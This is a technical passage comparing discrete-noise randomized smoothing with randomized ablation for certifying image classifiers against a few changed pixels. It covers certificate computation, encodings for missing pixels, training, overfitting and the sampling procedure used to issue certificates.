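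Some of the probabilities are too small for standard floating-point numbers, which only go down to around 10^-308. With κ = 0.1, for example, the probability that an ImageNet copy keeps all 150,528 of its values is 10^-150,528. Working with logarithms avoids this limit but introduces rounding errors of unknown size, which could make a certificate false. Lee and colleagues instead set κ to a whole-number percentage and scaled everything up to integers of unlimited length. Where they had to round, they rounded the threshold up, so the certificate stayed valid.

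Computing each threshold took under a second on MNIST but about four days on ImageNet. This computation is needed only once for each combination of κ and radius, because the same threshold applies to every network and every image of that size.

Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, removed nearly all of this work by observing that values the attacker doesn't change have the same probabilities under both images, so those probabilities cancel from the ratio. Only the ρ changed positions matter, whatever the image size. For black-and-white images, the copies fall into ρ + 1 groups according to how many of those positions the noise flipped. With κ = 0.8 and four changed pixels, the calculation fits into a small table.

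| Flipped among the four changed pixels | Probability under the original | Probability under the attacked image |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4096 | 0.0016 |
| 1 | 0.4096 | 0.0256 |
| 2 | 0.1536 | 0.1536 |
| 3 | 0.0256 | 0.4096 |
| 4 | 0.0016 | 0.4096 |

The top three groups give the label 0.9728 of the vote on the original image but only 0.1808 on the attacked one. The label needs another 0.3192 on the attacked image to reach one half. In the next group, the label's vote share is 16 times as large on the attacked image as on the original, so another 0.020 on the original is enough. The label therefore needs about 0.993 of the vote on the original image.

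With more than two possible values, a changed position can show the original value, the attacker's value or something else. The ratio depends only on how many more positions show the original value than the attacker's, so the outcomes fall into 2ρ + 1 groups. Bojchevski and colleagues matched Lee and colleagues' certified accuracies on ImageNet in 2.5 milliseconds instead of four days. An earlier fast method, based on general measures of distance between probability distributions, took 28 milliseconds but certified only 36% of the images at one changed value, compared with 54% for Bojchevski and colleagues.

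They also let the noise flip ones and zeros at different rates. Many kinds of data are mostly zeros, and flipping zeros as often as ones adds so many false ones that they outnumber the real ones. In a citation network with 2,810 papers, flipping just 1% of the possible links would add about 28 random links per paper, when the average paper has six. Separate rates avoid this. On black-and-white MNIST, lowering the rate for black pixels from 0.2 to 0.1 while keeping 0.2 for white pixels certified many more images against pixels being turned off, and about as many as before against pixels being turned on. A guarantee against any ρ changes must cover every mix of pixels turned on and off, so a gain against one kind of change does not by itself give a larger ρ.

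### Converting a Gaussian certificate

Before these methods existed, the obvious way to certify against changed pixels was to convert a Gaussian-noise certificate for L2 distance. If individual values lie between 0 and 1, an L2 certificate of radius √r covers changes to any r of them.

On black-and-white images, Lee and colleagues could compare the two certificates on one network, because adding Gaussian noise to each pixel and then rounding to black or white is equivalent to applying discrete noise. A standard deviation of about 0.59 corresponds to κ = 0.8. For one changed pixel, the Gaussian certificate then requires a vote share of 95.4%, while the discrete certificate requires 87.5%. The Gaussian requirement is higher because that certificate must also hold for classifiers that use the unrounded values, whereas this network receives only the rounded image.

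| Certified accuracy on black-and-white MNIST | 1 pixel | 2 pixels | 3 pixels | 4 pixels | 5 pixels | 6 pixels | 7 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete noise, discrete certificate | 92.1% | 77.4% | 53.9% | 52.4% | 35.7% | 20.2% | 9.7% |
| The same network, Gaussian certificate | 83.0% | 55.7% | 27.2% | 11.9% | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Network trained on Gaussian noise, Gaussian certificate | 88.4% | 70.1% | 46.4% | 25.2% | 7.8% | 0% | 0% |

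The first two rows use the same votes and differ only in the proof. The average radius is 3.46 pixels with the discrete certificate and 1.80 with the Gaussian one. Training on unrounded Gaussian noise gives the network more information and raises the average to 2.38, but this does not make up for the weaker proof. On ImageNet, discrete noise also did better than Gaussian noise at every radius from 1 to 7 colour values, with 53.8% against 37.2% at radius 1 and 17.6% against 13.8% at radius 7.

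### Discrete noise as ablation with the gaps painted over

Discrete noise is equivalent to removing each value with a fixed probability, as in ablation, and then filling every gap with a value drawn at random from all the possible ones. The new value occasionally equals the original. With 256 possible values, retaining each value in the image with probability 9.65% and replacing the rest this way produces random copies with exactly the same distribution as discrete noise with κ = 0.1.

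Any ablation certificate therefore also holds for discrete noise at the corresponding retained fraction. If the random draw removes every changed value, the original and attacked images give the same ablated copy, and filling its removed pixels with random values gives the same distribution of noisy copies. A certificate calculated directly for the noise can be larger, because the filling also makes the attacker's values harder to tell from random ones. Similarly, Chen and colleagues proved that randomly replacing words in a prompt certifies at least as many changed words as masking them does at the same vote share. Replacement can certify more when the vocabulary is finite, but the difference vanishes as the vocabulary grows.

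The painting step reduces accuracy, however. A network that receives an ablated copy could always paint the gaps itself before labelling the image, so the best possible network for ablated copies is at least as accurate as the best one for painted copies. It should normally be more accurate, because it can ignore the missing values instead of working out which values are genuine.

When there are many possible values, a random replacement almost never matches the attacker's value. A copy that shows one of the attacker's values almost certainly came from the attacked image, and a copy that shows an original value at a changed position almost certainly came from the original. The only copies that both images produce with similar probability are those in which the noise has replaced all ρ changed values. This happens with probability (1 − κ)^ρ, so the certificate needs approximately

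p − (1 − (1 − κ)^ρ) > 0.5.

This is the ablation condition with each value retained independently with probability κ. The separation is complete under ablation because the likelihood ratio is always exactly 0 or 1, as *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) notes for masked text. With κ = 0.1 and one changed value, the approximation requires a vote share of 0.600, and the exact calculation with 256 values requires 0.596.

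The approximation breaks down when the required vote share is close to 1. With κ = 0.4 and two changed values, (1 − κ)^ρ is 0.36, so ablation could not certify the image even with a unanimous vote. Discrete noise with 256 values can certify it if the vote share is above 99.8%. Discrete noise has no ceiling on the radius it can certify, which explains much of the pattern in Lee and colleagues' ImageNet results. A radius of 0 in the table means only that the correct label has a certified majority on the unchanged image.

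| κ | Radius 0 | 1 value | 2 values | 3 values | 4 values | 5 values | 6 values | 7 values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 66.6% | 41.2% | 38.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 65.0% | 53.8% | 35.6% | 33.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 59.2% | 51.6% | 31.4% | 30.0% | 27.4% | 23.4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 52.4% | 44.8% | 39.4% | 27.0% | 21.8% | 21.2% | 19.0% | 17.6% |
| 0.1 | 35.0% | 31.4% | 28.2% | 24.8% | 21.2% | 18.2% | 15.0% | 10.0% |

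In the row for κ = 0.4, the required vote share is 89.8% for one changed value, 99.8% for two, 99.91% for three and 99.999% for four. Certified accuracy drops sharply between one and two values, barely changes between two and three, and falls to zero at four because the sample is too small to establish the required share. Lee and colleagues drew 100,000 copies per image and required 99.9% confidence, so even a unanimous vote would establish only that the true share is at least about 99.993%.

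### Why a tight certificate can be the smaller one

Lee and colleagues' certificate and the ablation certificate are both tight. Jia and colleagues proved this for ablation after Bojchevski and colleagues had described the method as giving up tightness for speed. Tightness concerns only what can be proved from a given vote share, not how high a vote share a network can reach when its input is noisy or incomplete.

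Both experiments on ImageNet used a ResNet-50. With random-value noise at κ = 0.1, the network received about 10% of the original values mixed with random ones, and 35.0% of the images had a certified majority for the correct label. At κ = 0.2, the figure was 52.4%. Levine and Feizi's classifier received only 2.0% of the pixels, with the rest marked as missing, and reached 61.0% accuracy. An attacker's change appears in only 2.0% of the ablated copies, compared with 10% or more of the noisy ones, so the ablation certificate is much larger even though its proof makes slightly less use of each vote.

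### Counting the information in each copy

Levine and Feizi tried to quantify this advantage by calculating how many bits of information each random copy contains about the original image. Their example was an ImageNet-sized image with 150,528 values, each with 256 possible levels. They set both methods to require the same vote share, 0.596, to certify a prediction against one changed value, which meant using κ = 0.1 for discrete noise and retaining 14,521 values for ablation.

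They assumed that every level is equally likely and that the values are independent. Each retained value then provides 8 bits, so an ablated copy contains

8 × 14,521 = 116,168 bits.

For a noisy copy, the information per value is

8 + κ log₂ κ + (1 − κ) log₂((1 − κ)/255),

which is 0.336 bits at κ = 0.1, or about 50,590 bits for the whole image. The ablated copy contains 2.3 times as much.

The equivalence with painted-over ablation explains the difference. The 14,521 retained values are 9.65% of the total, exactly the fraction that discrete noise with κ = 0.1 retains before painting. Both schemes start from the same surviving values, but discrete noise loses about 65,000 bits because painting hides which values survived.

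This difference depends on how many bits each value carries. If both methods acted on whole pixels with 24-bit colour, the same assumptions would give about 2.40 bits per pixel for ablation and 1.93 for noise, a ratio of only 1.24. Real photographs also don't fit these assumptions. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, so an extra retained pixel adds less than its full number of bits, while a random colour often stands out from its surroundings. Levine and Feizi acknowledge that uniform data is an unrealistic model of images and use it only as an illustration.

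Black-and-white images are a harder test for the argument. In the table below, both methods must again reach the same vote share, and black and white are assumed to be equally likely.

| Changed pixels | κ | Required vote share | Noise, bits per pixel | Ablation, bits per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 87.5% | 0.278 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 96.9% | 0.278 | 0.271 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 99.2% | 0.278 | 0.202 |
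| 4 | 0.8 | 99.3% | 0.278 | 0.156 |
| 8 | 0.6 | 86.8% | 0.029 | 0.056 |

Ablation provides more information than random-value noise when one pixel has changed, but at κ = 0.8 noise provides more when two or more have changed. With four changed pixels, a noisy copy contains nearly twice as much information as an ablated one, so Levine and Feizi's argument does not hold in general.

The last row shows that the reversal depends on the vote share rather than on the number of changed pixels. With κ = 0.6, noise certifies eight pixels at a vote share of 86.8%, and an ablated copy that needs the same share to certify eight pixels contains about twice as much information. Noise does better in this comparison only when the vote must be almost unanimous, above roughly 97%. Near ablation's ceiling, a more one-sided vote can barely increase its certified radius, whereas with noise the radius can still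 grow over the last fraction of a percentage point. This doesn't help a classifier whose vote share is typically near 90%.

### Results on MNIST

Levine and Feizi compared their best results with the published results of Lee and colleagues. On MNIST, the median certified robustness was 8 pixels for ablation and 4 for discrete noise. The two experiments differed in several ways, some of which favoured discrete noise.

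Lee and colleagues first turned every MNIST pixel black or white, whereas Levine and Feizi kept the grey levels. This made the task easier for discrete noise, because its certificate gains the most over the ablation condition when pixels have only two possible values, and because an attacker cannot use intermediate greys. A system that rounds a greyscale image before classifying it can also apply the black-and-white certificate to the original image, since changing one grey pixel changes at most one rounded pixel.

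The choice of κ, however, may have made random-value noise perform worse than it could. Lee and colleagues tried seven values between 0.72 and 0.96 and picked the one with the largest average radius on a separate set of images, but they calculated those radii with the weaker Gaussian certificate. The value they picked, κ = 0.8, is therefore not necessarily the best for the discrete certificate. A lower κ reduces the required vote share at every radius but makes the copies noisier.

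The median of 4 is also sensitive to small differences in the network. Certified accuracy is similar at 3 pixels (53.9%) and 4 pixels (52.4%) because the required vote shares, 99.2% and 99.3%, are almost the same. At 5 pixels the required share rises to 99.7% and certified accuracy falls to 35.7%. A slightly weaker network could have dropped below 50% at both 3 and 4 pixels, which would have lowered the median to 2.

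Both networks were small, but Lee and colleagues used one with four layers, two of them convolutional, and Levine and Feizi used a simple convolutional network of their own. Lee and colleagues also sampled ten times as many copies and used a stricter confidence level, but Levine and Feizi found the same medians when they repeated their certification with those settings. None of these differences looks large enough to explain a factor of two, but determining how much of it is due to the null value would require a new experiment with the same network, the same version of the images and a freshly tuned κ.

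### Results on colour images

The published medians on ImageNet are 16 whole pixels for ablation and 1 single colour value for discrete noise. In whole pixels, the median for discrete noise is 0.

Jia and colleagues also compared the methods for the top label, using the same settings as in their top-three experiment. They made the comparison in whole pixels, dividing the discrete-noise radius by three, and again used the best of five noise levels for each kind of noise at each number of pixels.

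| Certified accuracy | 1 pixel | 2 pixels | 3 pixels | 4 pixels | 5 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Gaussian noise | 11.8% | 5.6% | 1.8% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, discrete noise | 18.8% | 1.8% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, ablation | 70.4% | 68.0% | 67.0% | 64.6% | 61.0% |
| ImageNet, Gaussian noise | 22.6% | 15.2% | 12.0% | 8.8% | 0% |
| ImageNet, discrete noise | 33.8% | 19.6% | 10.4% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
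| ImageNet, ablation | 60.2% | 60.0% | 59.6% | 58.8% | 58.6% |

The gap is very large, particularly on CIFAR-10, where discrete noise certifies almost nothing beyond one changed pixel. It does worse there than Gaussian noise at two and three pixels, even though it was designed for this kind of attack.

Part of the gap comes from applying the noise to separate colour values. Dividing the radius by three is correct for that version, but a designer certifying whole pixels would randomize whole pixels. If separate noise keeps 10% of the values, it needs a vote share of about 76% to certify one pixel, because any of the pixel's three values may survive. Noise that kept or replaced all three values together could keep 26% of the pixels and need the same vote share. The network would then receive much more of the picture, and the kept pixels would have their true colours. Neither Levine and Feizi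 nor Jia and colleagues included this version, so their colour results overstate how much worse random values are than null values.

Counting single colour values avoids the problem, since separate noise is designed for that attack. A certificate for a number of whole pixels also covers the same number of single values, so Jia and colleagues' ablation results are comparable with Lee and colleagues' original ImageNet results without any division. At one value, ablation certifies at least 60.2% of the images and discrete noise 53.8%, a modest difference for samples of 500 images. At five values, the figures are 58.6% and 23.4%. The comparison slightly favours the noise, because the ablation figures also cover attackers who change all three colours of each pixel. Ablation therefore keeps its advantage on ImageNet in the fairest comparison that the published figures allow, and the advantage grows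 with the number of changes.

### Data on which noise does as well or better

The advantage does not extend to every kind of data. Bojchevski and colleagues compared the two schemes on Cora-ML, a dataset of research papers, each with 2,879 binary features that record which words appear in its abstract. Fewer than 2% of these features are ones. The average certified radius was 2.03 changed features with ordinary discrete noise at κ = 0.9 and 2.01 with ablation that retained 20% of the features. They chose settings that kept accuracy on unchanged data reasonable.

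Separate noise rates for ones and zeros did much better than either. Turning off 60% of the ones and turning on 1% of the zeros gave average radii of 9.99 deleted words and 3.38 added words. Turning off 80% of the ones and never turning on a zero raised the average radius for deletions to 18.66 but lowered the one for additions to 2.14.

The last setting resembles ablation with zero as the null value. Its two radii differ so much because the attacker's additions and deletions are not equivalent here. If the attacker adds a word, the noise removes it with probability 0.8. Three added words all disappear with probability 0.512 and four with probability 0.410, so no vote can certify more than three additions. If the attacker deletes words, every noisy copy of the attacked text could also have come from the original, so a sufficiently one-sided vote can certify any number of deletions.

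This asymmetry suits text and networks, where a zero usually means something is absent and there are very few ones to protect. In a photograph, a black pixel is as informative as a bright one, so zero cannot also serve as the null value.

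## Encoding missing pixels and training the base classifier

Most of an MNIST picture is black background, and a retained black pixel is useful evidence. For example, a black pixel in the middle of a 0 helps to rule out an 8. The designer therefore has to encode null pixels differently from every colour, and then train a network on pictures that consist almost entirely of null pixels.

### Two channels in place of one

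Levine and Feizi encode each grey value s, scaled between 0 and 1, as the pair (s, 1 − s), so the first channel holds the picture and the second holds its negative. They encode a removed pixel as (0, 0).

| Pixel | First channel | Second channel | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Mid-grey | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Black | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Null | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The five-pixel copy [null, 1, null, 0, 1] from the first section becomes two rows, [0, 1, 0, 0, 1] and [0, 0, 0, 1, 0]. The first row replaces each null with 0, the value for black. The second row has a 1 only at position 4, the only pixel that is black in the copy.

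A colour pixel gets six channels instead of three: red, green, blue, 1 − red, 1 − green and 1 − blue. Pure red, for example, is (1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1), and a missing pixel (null) is six zeros.

Levine and Feizi also wanted null to be equally far from every colour, so that the network would not be biased towards treating a missing pixel as a particular colour. The distance from null to every grey is 1 when measured as the sum of the absolute differences, but the Euclidean distance is 1 for black and white and only 0.71 for mid-grey.

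The negative channel could be replaced by a marker channel that is 1 for a retained pixel and 0 for a missing one. The marker is the sum of the grey value and its negative, and the first layer of a convolutional network computes weighted sums of its input channels, so it can compute the same things from either pair. Colour images would then need four channels (red, green, blue and the marker) instead of six. Using six may change how training proceeds, but it doesn't enlarge the set of functions that the network can represent.

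On ImageNet, Levine and Feizi shifted and scaled each colour channel to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 before applying the encoding. The two halves of each pair still add up to 1, so null remains distinct, but it is no longer equally far from every colour. An average value becomes (0, 1), at a summed distance of 1 from null. A value two standard deviations above the mean becomes (2, −1), at a distance of 3, and a value two standard deviations below it becomes (−2, 3), at a distance of 5. A missing pixel is therefore closer to an average tone than to a very dark or very bright one. This probably matters little, because the first layer can still separate missing pixels from colours by adding the channels.

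Words and other discrete symbols have no negative. *RS-Del* (2023), which uses ablation as a baseline for classifying sequences, instead adds a null symbol to the list of possible symbols.

### Grey as the null value

A simpler option is to replace every removed pixel with the mean pixel value of the training set. Hosseini and colleagues did something similar in their uncertified defence, which used pixel values from −1 to 1 and set dropped values to 0 (mid-grey). Levine and Feizi compared the mean encoding with their own, retaining 45 pixels per image on MNIST and 75 on CIFAR-10.

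| Dataset | Null value | Accuracy | Abstentions | Median certified robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Doubled channels | 96.72% | 0.45% | 8 |
| MNIST | Mean value | 96.27% | 0.43% | 7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Doubled channels | 78.25% | 0.93% | 7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Mean value | 77.71% | 1.05% | 7 |

Encoding missing pixels with the mean lowers accuracy by about half a percentage point on each dataset. The lower median radius on MNIST may also reflect a small change, because a radius of 8 needs a vote share above 0.878 and the median image may have fallen from just above that value to just below it. Levine and Feizi report a single figure for each setting and no spread over repeated training runs, so part of the difference could be due to chance.

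Encoding missing pixels as the mean grey works because few retained pixels have that exact colour. Most MNIST pixels are close to black or white, so a pixel in the exact dark grey of the mean is almost certainly missing, and retained black and white pixels both stay recognisable. Grey is more common in CIFAR-10 pictures, but few pixels match the mean exactly in all three colours. Discrete noise is at a disadvantage because it replaces pixels with random values, which don't show the network which pixels are missing.

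Statistical work on missing data supports this explanation. Josse (2019), in *On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values*, showed that a learner can approach the best possible predictions after gaps are filled with a constant such as the mean, provided that the pattern of gaps is uninformative. Ablation meets this condition because it picks the gaps at random. According to *Simple Imputation Rules for Prediction with Missing Data* (2021), good prediction depends on whether missing values can still be identified after they are filled in. For discrete data, a fill-in value that never occurs naturally ensures this, and the doubled channels provide such a value. *What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?* (2021) extends the result to almost every way of filling gaps. Given these theorems, it is unsurprising that the two encodings perform similarly. However, the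 theorems assume unlimited training data and a sufficiently flexible learner, so they can't be used to predict which encoding will do better with 50,000 training pictures.

Mean encoding keeps the input at three channels, so a designer can start from a network already trained on ordinary photographs. The doubled encoding needs a new first layer.

### Which fill-ins keep the certificate valid

The certificate holds for both encodings because its proof requires only that the base classifier receive the same input from the original and attacked images whenever none of the randomly retained pixels has been changed. Filling the missing pixels with a constant ensures this, as does any fill-in calculated only from the retained pixels and their positions. Jia and colleagues accordingly state their version of the certificate for a median value, a mean value or a special symbol.

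Some natural choices fail the requirement. If the gaps were filled with the average colour of the image being classified, an attacker's pixel would shift that average and could change every copy, even those that leave the pixel out. The hit probability Δ would then no longer limit the attack's effect. Adjusting the contrast of the whole image before ablating it would cause the same problem.

The choice of which pixels to keep must also be independent of the image. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) trained CIFAR-10 networks on only 5% of each image's pixels with little loss of accuracy. They kept the pixels that mattered most to an earlier network, and found these far more predictive than an equal number of random ones. An ablation classifier can't choose pixels this way, because an attacker could alter pixels so that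 they are selected.

Even among valid encodings, the size of the certificate can differ, because a network that confuses gaps with colours mislabels more copies.

### Training on random copies

The network that Levine and Feizi train is the base classifier, not the smoothed one. For each minibatch, the small group of pictures used in one training step, the program does the following:

1. It draws a new random set of k positions.
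2. It replaces all other pixels with null in every picture of the minibatch.
3. It adjusts the network's weights to make the correct labels more likely.

Training uses the same k as the later vote, so each k needs its own network. Sharing one random set of pixels across a minibatch makes training faster but reduces variety. MNIST's 60,000 training pictures form 469 minibatches of up to 128, so 400 passes use about 188,000 random sets, compared with 24 million if each picture had its own. Each picture still gets a new set on every pass. Sharing sets can't invalidate a certificate, because certification treats the trained network as fixed.

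| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Two convolutional and three fully connected layers | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
| Input channels | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Passes through the data | 400 | 400 | 36 |
| Minibatch size | 128 | 128 | 256 |
| Learning rate | 0.01, then 0.001 after 200 passes | 0.01, then 0.001 after 200 passes | 0.1 for 21 passes, 0.01 for 10, 0.001 for 5 |
| Penalty on large weights | None | 0.0005 | 0.0001 |
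| Random changes to pictures | None listed | Shifts and mirror images | Resizing, cropping and mirror images |

All three use stochastic gradient descent with a momentum of 0.9. ResNets are a standard family of deep convolutional networks, and the number in each network's name is its number of layers. Levine and Feizi changed only the number of input channels. They also published their code, which Jia and colleagues reused with a deeper ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10.

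Training on sparse pictures is essential, because a network trained on whole pictures does badly when most pixels are missing. Carter and colleagues reduced CIFAR-10 test pictures to the 5% of pixels that mattered most to one ResNet-18, which labelled 94.8% of the reduced pictures correctly. A second ResNet-18, trained the same way from a different random start, labelled only 25.8% of them correctly.

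Training and testing may not need exactly the same k. Hosseini and colleagues trained one ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 pictures with 90% of the values removed and another on pictures where the fraction removed varied at random between 0 and 100%. The first reached 81.1% accuracy and the second 83.0% when tested with 90% of the values removed. These figures aren't comparable with Levine and Feizi's, because Hosseini and colleagues removed each colour value separately, which left about 27% of the pixels with at least one of their colours. But the two networks differ only in how much of each picture they saw during training, so varying k during training is a promising change. It would also allow one network to be used for every value of k.

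Deeper networks did better in the same experiments. With 90% of the values removed in both training and testing, a ResNet-20 reached 75.2%, a ResNet-56 79.4% and a ResNet-110 81.1%. In the network trained only on these ablated images, the first-layer filters had large weights only at their centres, so the layer mostly passed on scaled versions of single values instead of detecting edges.

Whole-pixel ablation should have a similar effect, since the retained pixels are scattered and have few close neighbours for a small filter to compare. With 75 pixels retained on CIFAR-10, about 55% of them have no other retained pixel among the eight around them. With 1,000 retained on ImageNet, about 85% are isolated in this way. Later layers, which combine larger areas, therefore have to make most of the comparisons between retained pixels.

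### Overfitting on CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10, the network overfitted heavily, meaning that it labeled its training pictures much more accurately than new ones. Levine and Feizi did not expect this, because random ablation gives the network a different copy of each picture on every pass. There are about 10^115 ways to retain 75 of 1,024 pixels, so the network almost certainly never sees the same copy twice. The accuracies below are for single ablated copies, before any vote.

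| Retained pixels k | ResNet-18, training | ResNet-18, test | ResNet-50, training | ResNet-50, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 83.16% | 57.72% | 83.89% | 57.58% |
| 50 | 96.63% | 68.29% | 96.91% | 69.45% |
| 75 | 99.33% | 74.08% | 99.09% | 75.22% |
| 100 | 99.76% | 77.88% | 99.66% | 79.54% |
| 125 | 99.91% | 80.48% | 99.78% | 81.83% |
| 150 | 99.95% | 83.16% | 99.92% | 84.43% |

At k = 75, the ResNet-18 labels 99.3% of the training copies correctly but only 74.1% of the test copies, probably because a few dozen pixels are enough to identify a training picture. Identifying one of 50,000 pictures takes about 16 bits of information, or about 23 bits if every shift and mirror image used in training is counted separately. A single colour pixel can hold up to 24 bits. Neighbouring pixels in real pictures share much of their information, but 75 pixels still contain far more than the network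 needs to identify a training picture and match it to its label.

Levine and Feizi also tried a ResNet-50, which is larger than the ResNet-18, and it was 1.1 to 1.7 percentage points more accurate on test copies at every k except 25. Its training accuracy was just as close to 100%, so memorising the training pictures does not by itself make a network worse on new ones. They computed their certificates with the ResNet-18 because the vote on each image takes 10,000 runs of the network and the ResNet-50 is much slower.

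Overfitting reduces certificates because the test accuracy in the table is also the average vote share of the correct label. At k = 75, a vote share of 0.993 certifies 8 pixels, while a share of 0.741 certifies only 3. The median certified radius is 7 pixels because vote shares differ widely between images. At least half of the test images must have a share above 0.914 to reach that radius, so the rest have an average share of at most 0.57. A better base classifier could improve most on these images.

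Overfitting can't be detected from the certificates, which remain valid but are smaller than they could have been. Training accuracy is also misleading. To check for overfitting, a practitioner can hold out some labelled images from training, ablate each one once with its own random set of pixels, and compare the base classifier's accuracy on these copies with its training accuracy. With 10,000 images, this takes about as many runs of the network as certifying one image, and it measures the average vote share to within about one percentage point. Accuracy after voting is a poor substitute because it makes the gap look smaller. At k = 75, accuracy after voting is 78.3%, four points higher than accuracy on single copies.

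### Transformers and image completion

Vision transformers offer another way to represent missing pixels. They divide a picture into patches and process them as a set, so a patch can be left out. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) recommends this for tests that hide parts of a picture to find out which parts a network relies on, because blacked-out regions bias the predictions of convolutional networks.

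Leaving out empty patches hardly helps when the retained pixels are scattered. With the common patch size of 16 by 16 pixels, an ImageNet picture has 196 patches, and retaining 1,000 random pixels leaves only about one patch empty. The other patches contain five retained pixels on average and still need a null value for their missing pixels. A transformer that treated each retained pixel as a separate item would need no null value, but it would have to process 1,000 items per copy.

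Another idea is to reconstruct the picture before classifying it. Because the reconstruction uses only the retained pixels, the ablation certificate would remain valid, but the reconstruction adds no information about the picture. It can help only by making the classifier easier to train or by drawing on what a network has learned from other pictures.

Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated Imputation-Classification for Supervised Learning with Missing Data*, train two networks together. The first fills gaps in the pictures, and the second sorts the completed pictures into the usual classes plus an extra class for pictures that had gaps. The first network learns to produce pictures that the second assigns to one of the usual classes. At intervals, the second network trains on the true labels alone, which keeps it from learning only to detect filled gaps. The first network also varies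 its completions randomly. This would not invalidate an ablation certificate, because identical ablated copies would still receive each label with the same probability.

On CIFAR-10 with 80% of the values missing at random, this system labels 53.8% of the pictures correctly, while the same small classifier with mean fill-in reaches 33.7%. This comparison exaggerates the likely benefit for ablation, because 90% of the training pictures were complete and the classifier with mean fill-in was trained on few gaps. When only 10% of the training pictures were complete, mean fill-in reached 51.9% and zero fill-in 55.4%, while GAIN, a method that learns to complete pictures separately from the classifier, reached 41.4%. An ablation classifier is trained only on incomplete pictures, so it is even better adapted to gaps.

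The 53.8% is also well below the 74.1% that Levine and Feizi's ResNet-18 achieves on single copies with only 7.3% of the pixels. Liu and colleagues used a ResNet-8, which reaches just 78% on complete pictures, so the difference may come from the network's size rather than the method.

*Generative Energy-Based Modeling of Binary Data with Hypernetworks* (2026) describes a system that restores a damaged MNIST picture and infers its label at the same time, by searching for a picture and label that together fit the visible pixels. With half the pixels missing, it gets 93.2% of the labels right, compared with 69.0% for an ordinary small network that works from a compressed version of the damaged picture. When ablation removes 94% of the pixels, Levine and Feizi's small convolutional network still correctly labels more than 87.8% of the ablated copies of each image for at least half of the test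 images.

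## Sampling the votes and issuing the certificate

A program can run the base classifier on only a small sample of the possible ablated copies, so it calculates the certified radius from a lower estimate of the vote share that is very unlikely to be too high. Levine and Feizi took their procedure from Cohen and colleagues, who had designed it for Gaussian noise. With Levine and Feizi's usual settings, the program does the following for each image:

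1. It draws 1,000 random sets of k pixels, runs the base classifier on the resulting copies and picks the label with the most votes.
2. It sets those votes aside, draws 10,000 new random sets and counts the votes for the chosen label.
3. From the new count, it computes a lower bound on the label's true vote share that holds with probability at least 1 − α.
4. If the lower bound is 0.5 or less, it abstains and issues no certificate.
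5. Otherwise, it finds the largest ρ for which the lower bound minus Δ is still above 0.5, and returns the label with that certified radius.

### From 9,000 votes to a radius of 8

Suppose the chosen label receives 9,000 of the 10,000 votes on an MNIST image, with k = 45 and α = 0.05. The observed share is 0.90, but the sample could slightly overstate the true share. The Clopper–Pearson method finds the true share at which 9,000 or more votes would occur in exactly 5% of samples, which is about 0.895. If the true share were any lower, a count this high would be even rarer.

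For eight changed pixels, Δ = 0.378 and 0.895 − 0.378 = 0.517, which is a majority. For nine, Δ = 0.414 and 0.895 − 0.414 = 0.481, which is below one half, so the certified radius is 8. Certifying a radius of 9 would take about 9,190 votes for the predicted class, although a share of 0.915 would be enough if it were known exactly.

The method uses the exact binomial distribution, so the bound is valid for any sample size. For m votes out of n, the bound equals the α quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters m and n − m + 1. The library function that Cohen and colleagues used returns a two-sided interval, so they gave it 2α to get a one-sided bound. Giving it α by mistake makes the certificate slightly smaller but still valid.

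### Why the label needs its own sample

The Clopper–Pearson bound is valid only if the program chooses the label before sampling the votes used to compute the bound. Suppose two labels each have half of the true vote. For a label chosen in advance, the lower bound exceeds 0.5 in at most 5% of samples. If the program picks whichever label leads in the same sample, it issues a false certificate whenever the sample overstates either label's share by enough to push the bound above 0.5, so the chance of error can be as high as 10%.

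The selection sample can be small because a wrong choice does little harm. If the program picks a label that lacks a true majority, the estimation sample will almost always give a lower bound below 0.5, and the program will abstain. Cohen and colleagues found that most of the votes usually go to a single label, and used only 100 copies for selection.

### The label returned in use

The certificate applies to the ideal smoothed classifier, which would count the votes of all possible copies. A deployed system can't count them all, so it estimates the winning label from its own sample. This estimate can be wrong even when the certificate is correct.

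For prediction, Cohen and colleagues compare the vote counts of the top two labels. If two equally popular labels would be unlikely to produce such a large gap, the program returns the leader, and otherwise it abstains. The chance of returning a label other than the ideal classifier's is at most α. With 10,000 copies and α = 0.05, the leader needs to be about 200 votes ahead if the two labels share all the votes, but only about 125 ahead if they share 4,000. The program can therefore return a label that has no majority and so gets no certificate under the majority condition.

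Abstentions are rare on ordinary images unless the copies contain very little information. On MNIST, Levine and Feizi's classifier abstained on 5.65% of the test images with 5 retained pixels and 0.16% with 100. They counted every abstention as an error in their accuracy figures. Using more copies also reduces abstentions. With Gaussian noise on ImageNet and α = 0.001, Cohen and colleagues' classifier abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. Accuracy was only slightly lower with 100 copies (65%) than with 10,000 (69%), because most abstentions were on images the classifier would have got wrong anyway.

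An attacker can make abstentions much more common without leaving the certified radius. If an image's vote share is only just above 0.878, the threshold for 8 pixels on MNIST, an attack on 8 pixels might lower the share to barely more than half. The ideal classifier would still return the same label, but a deployed system with 10,000 copies would abstain about 95% of the time.

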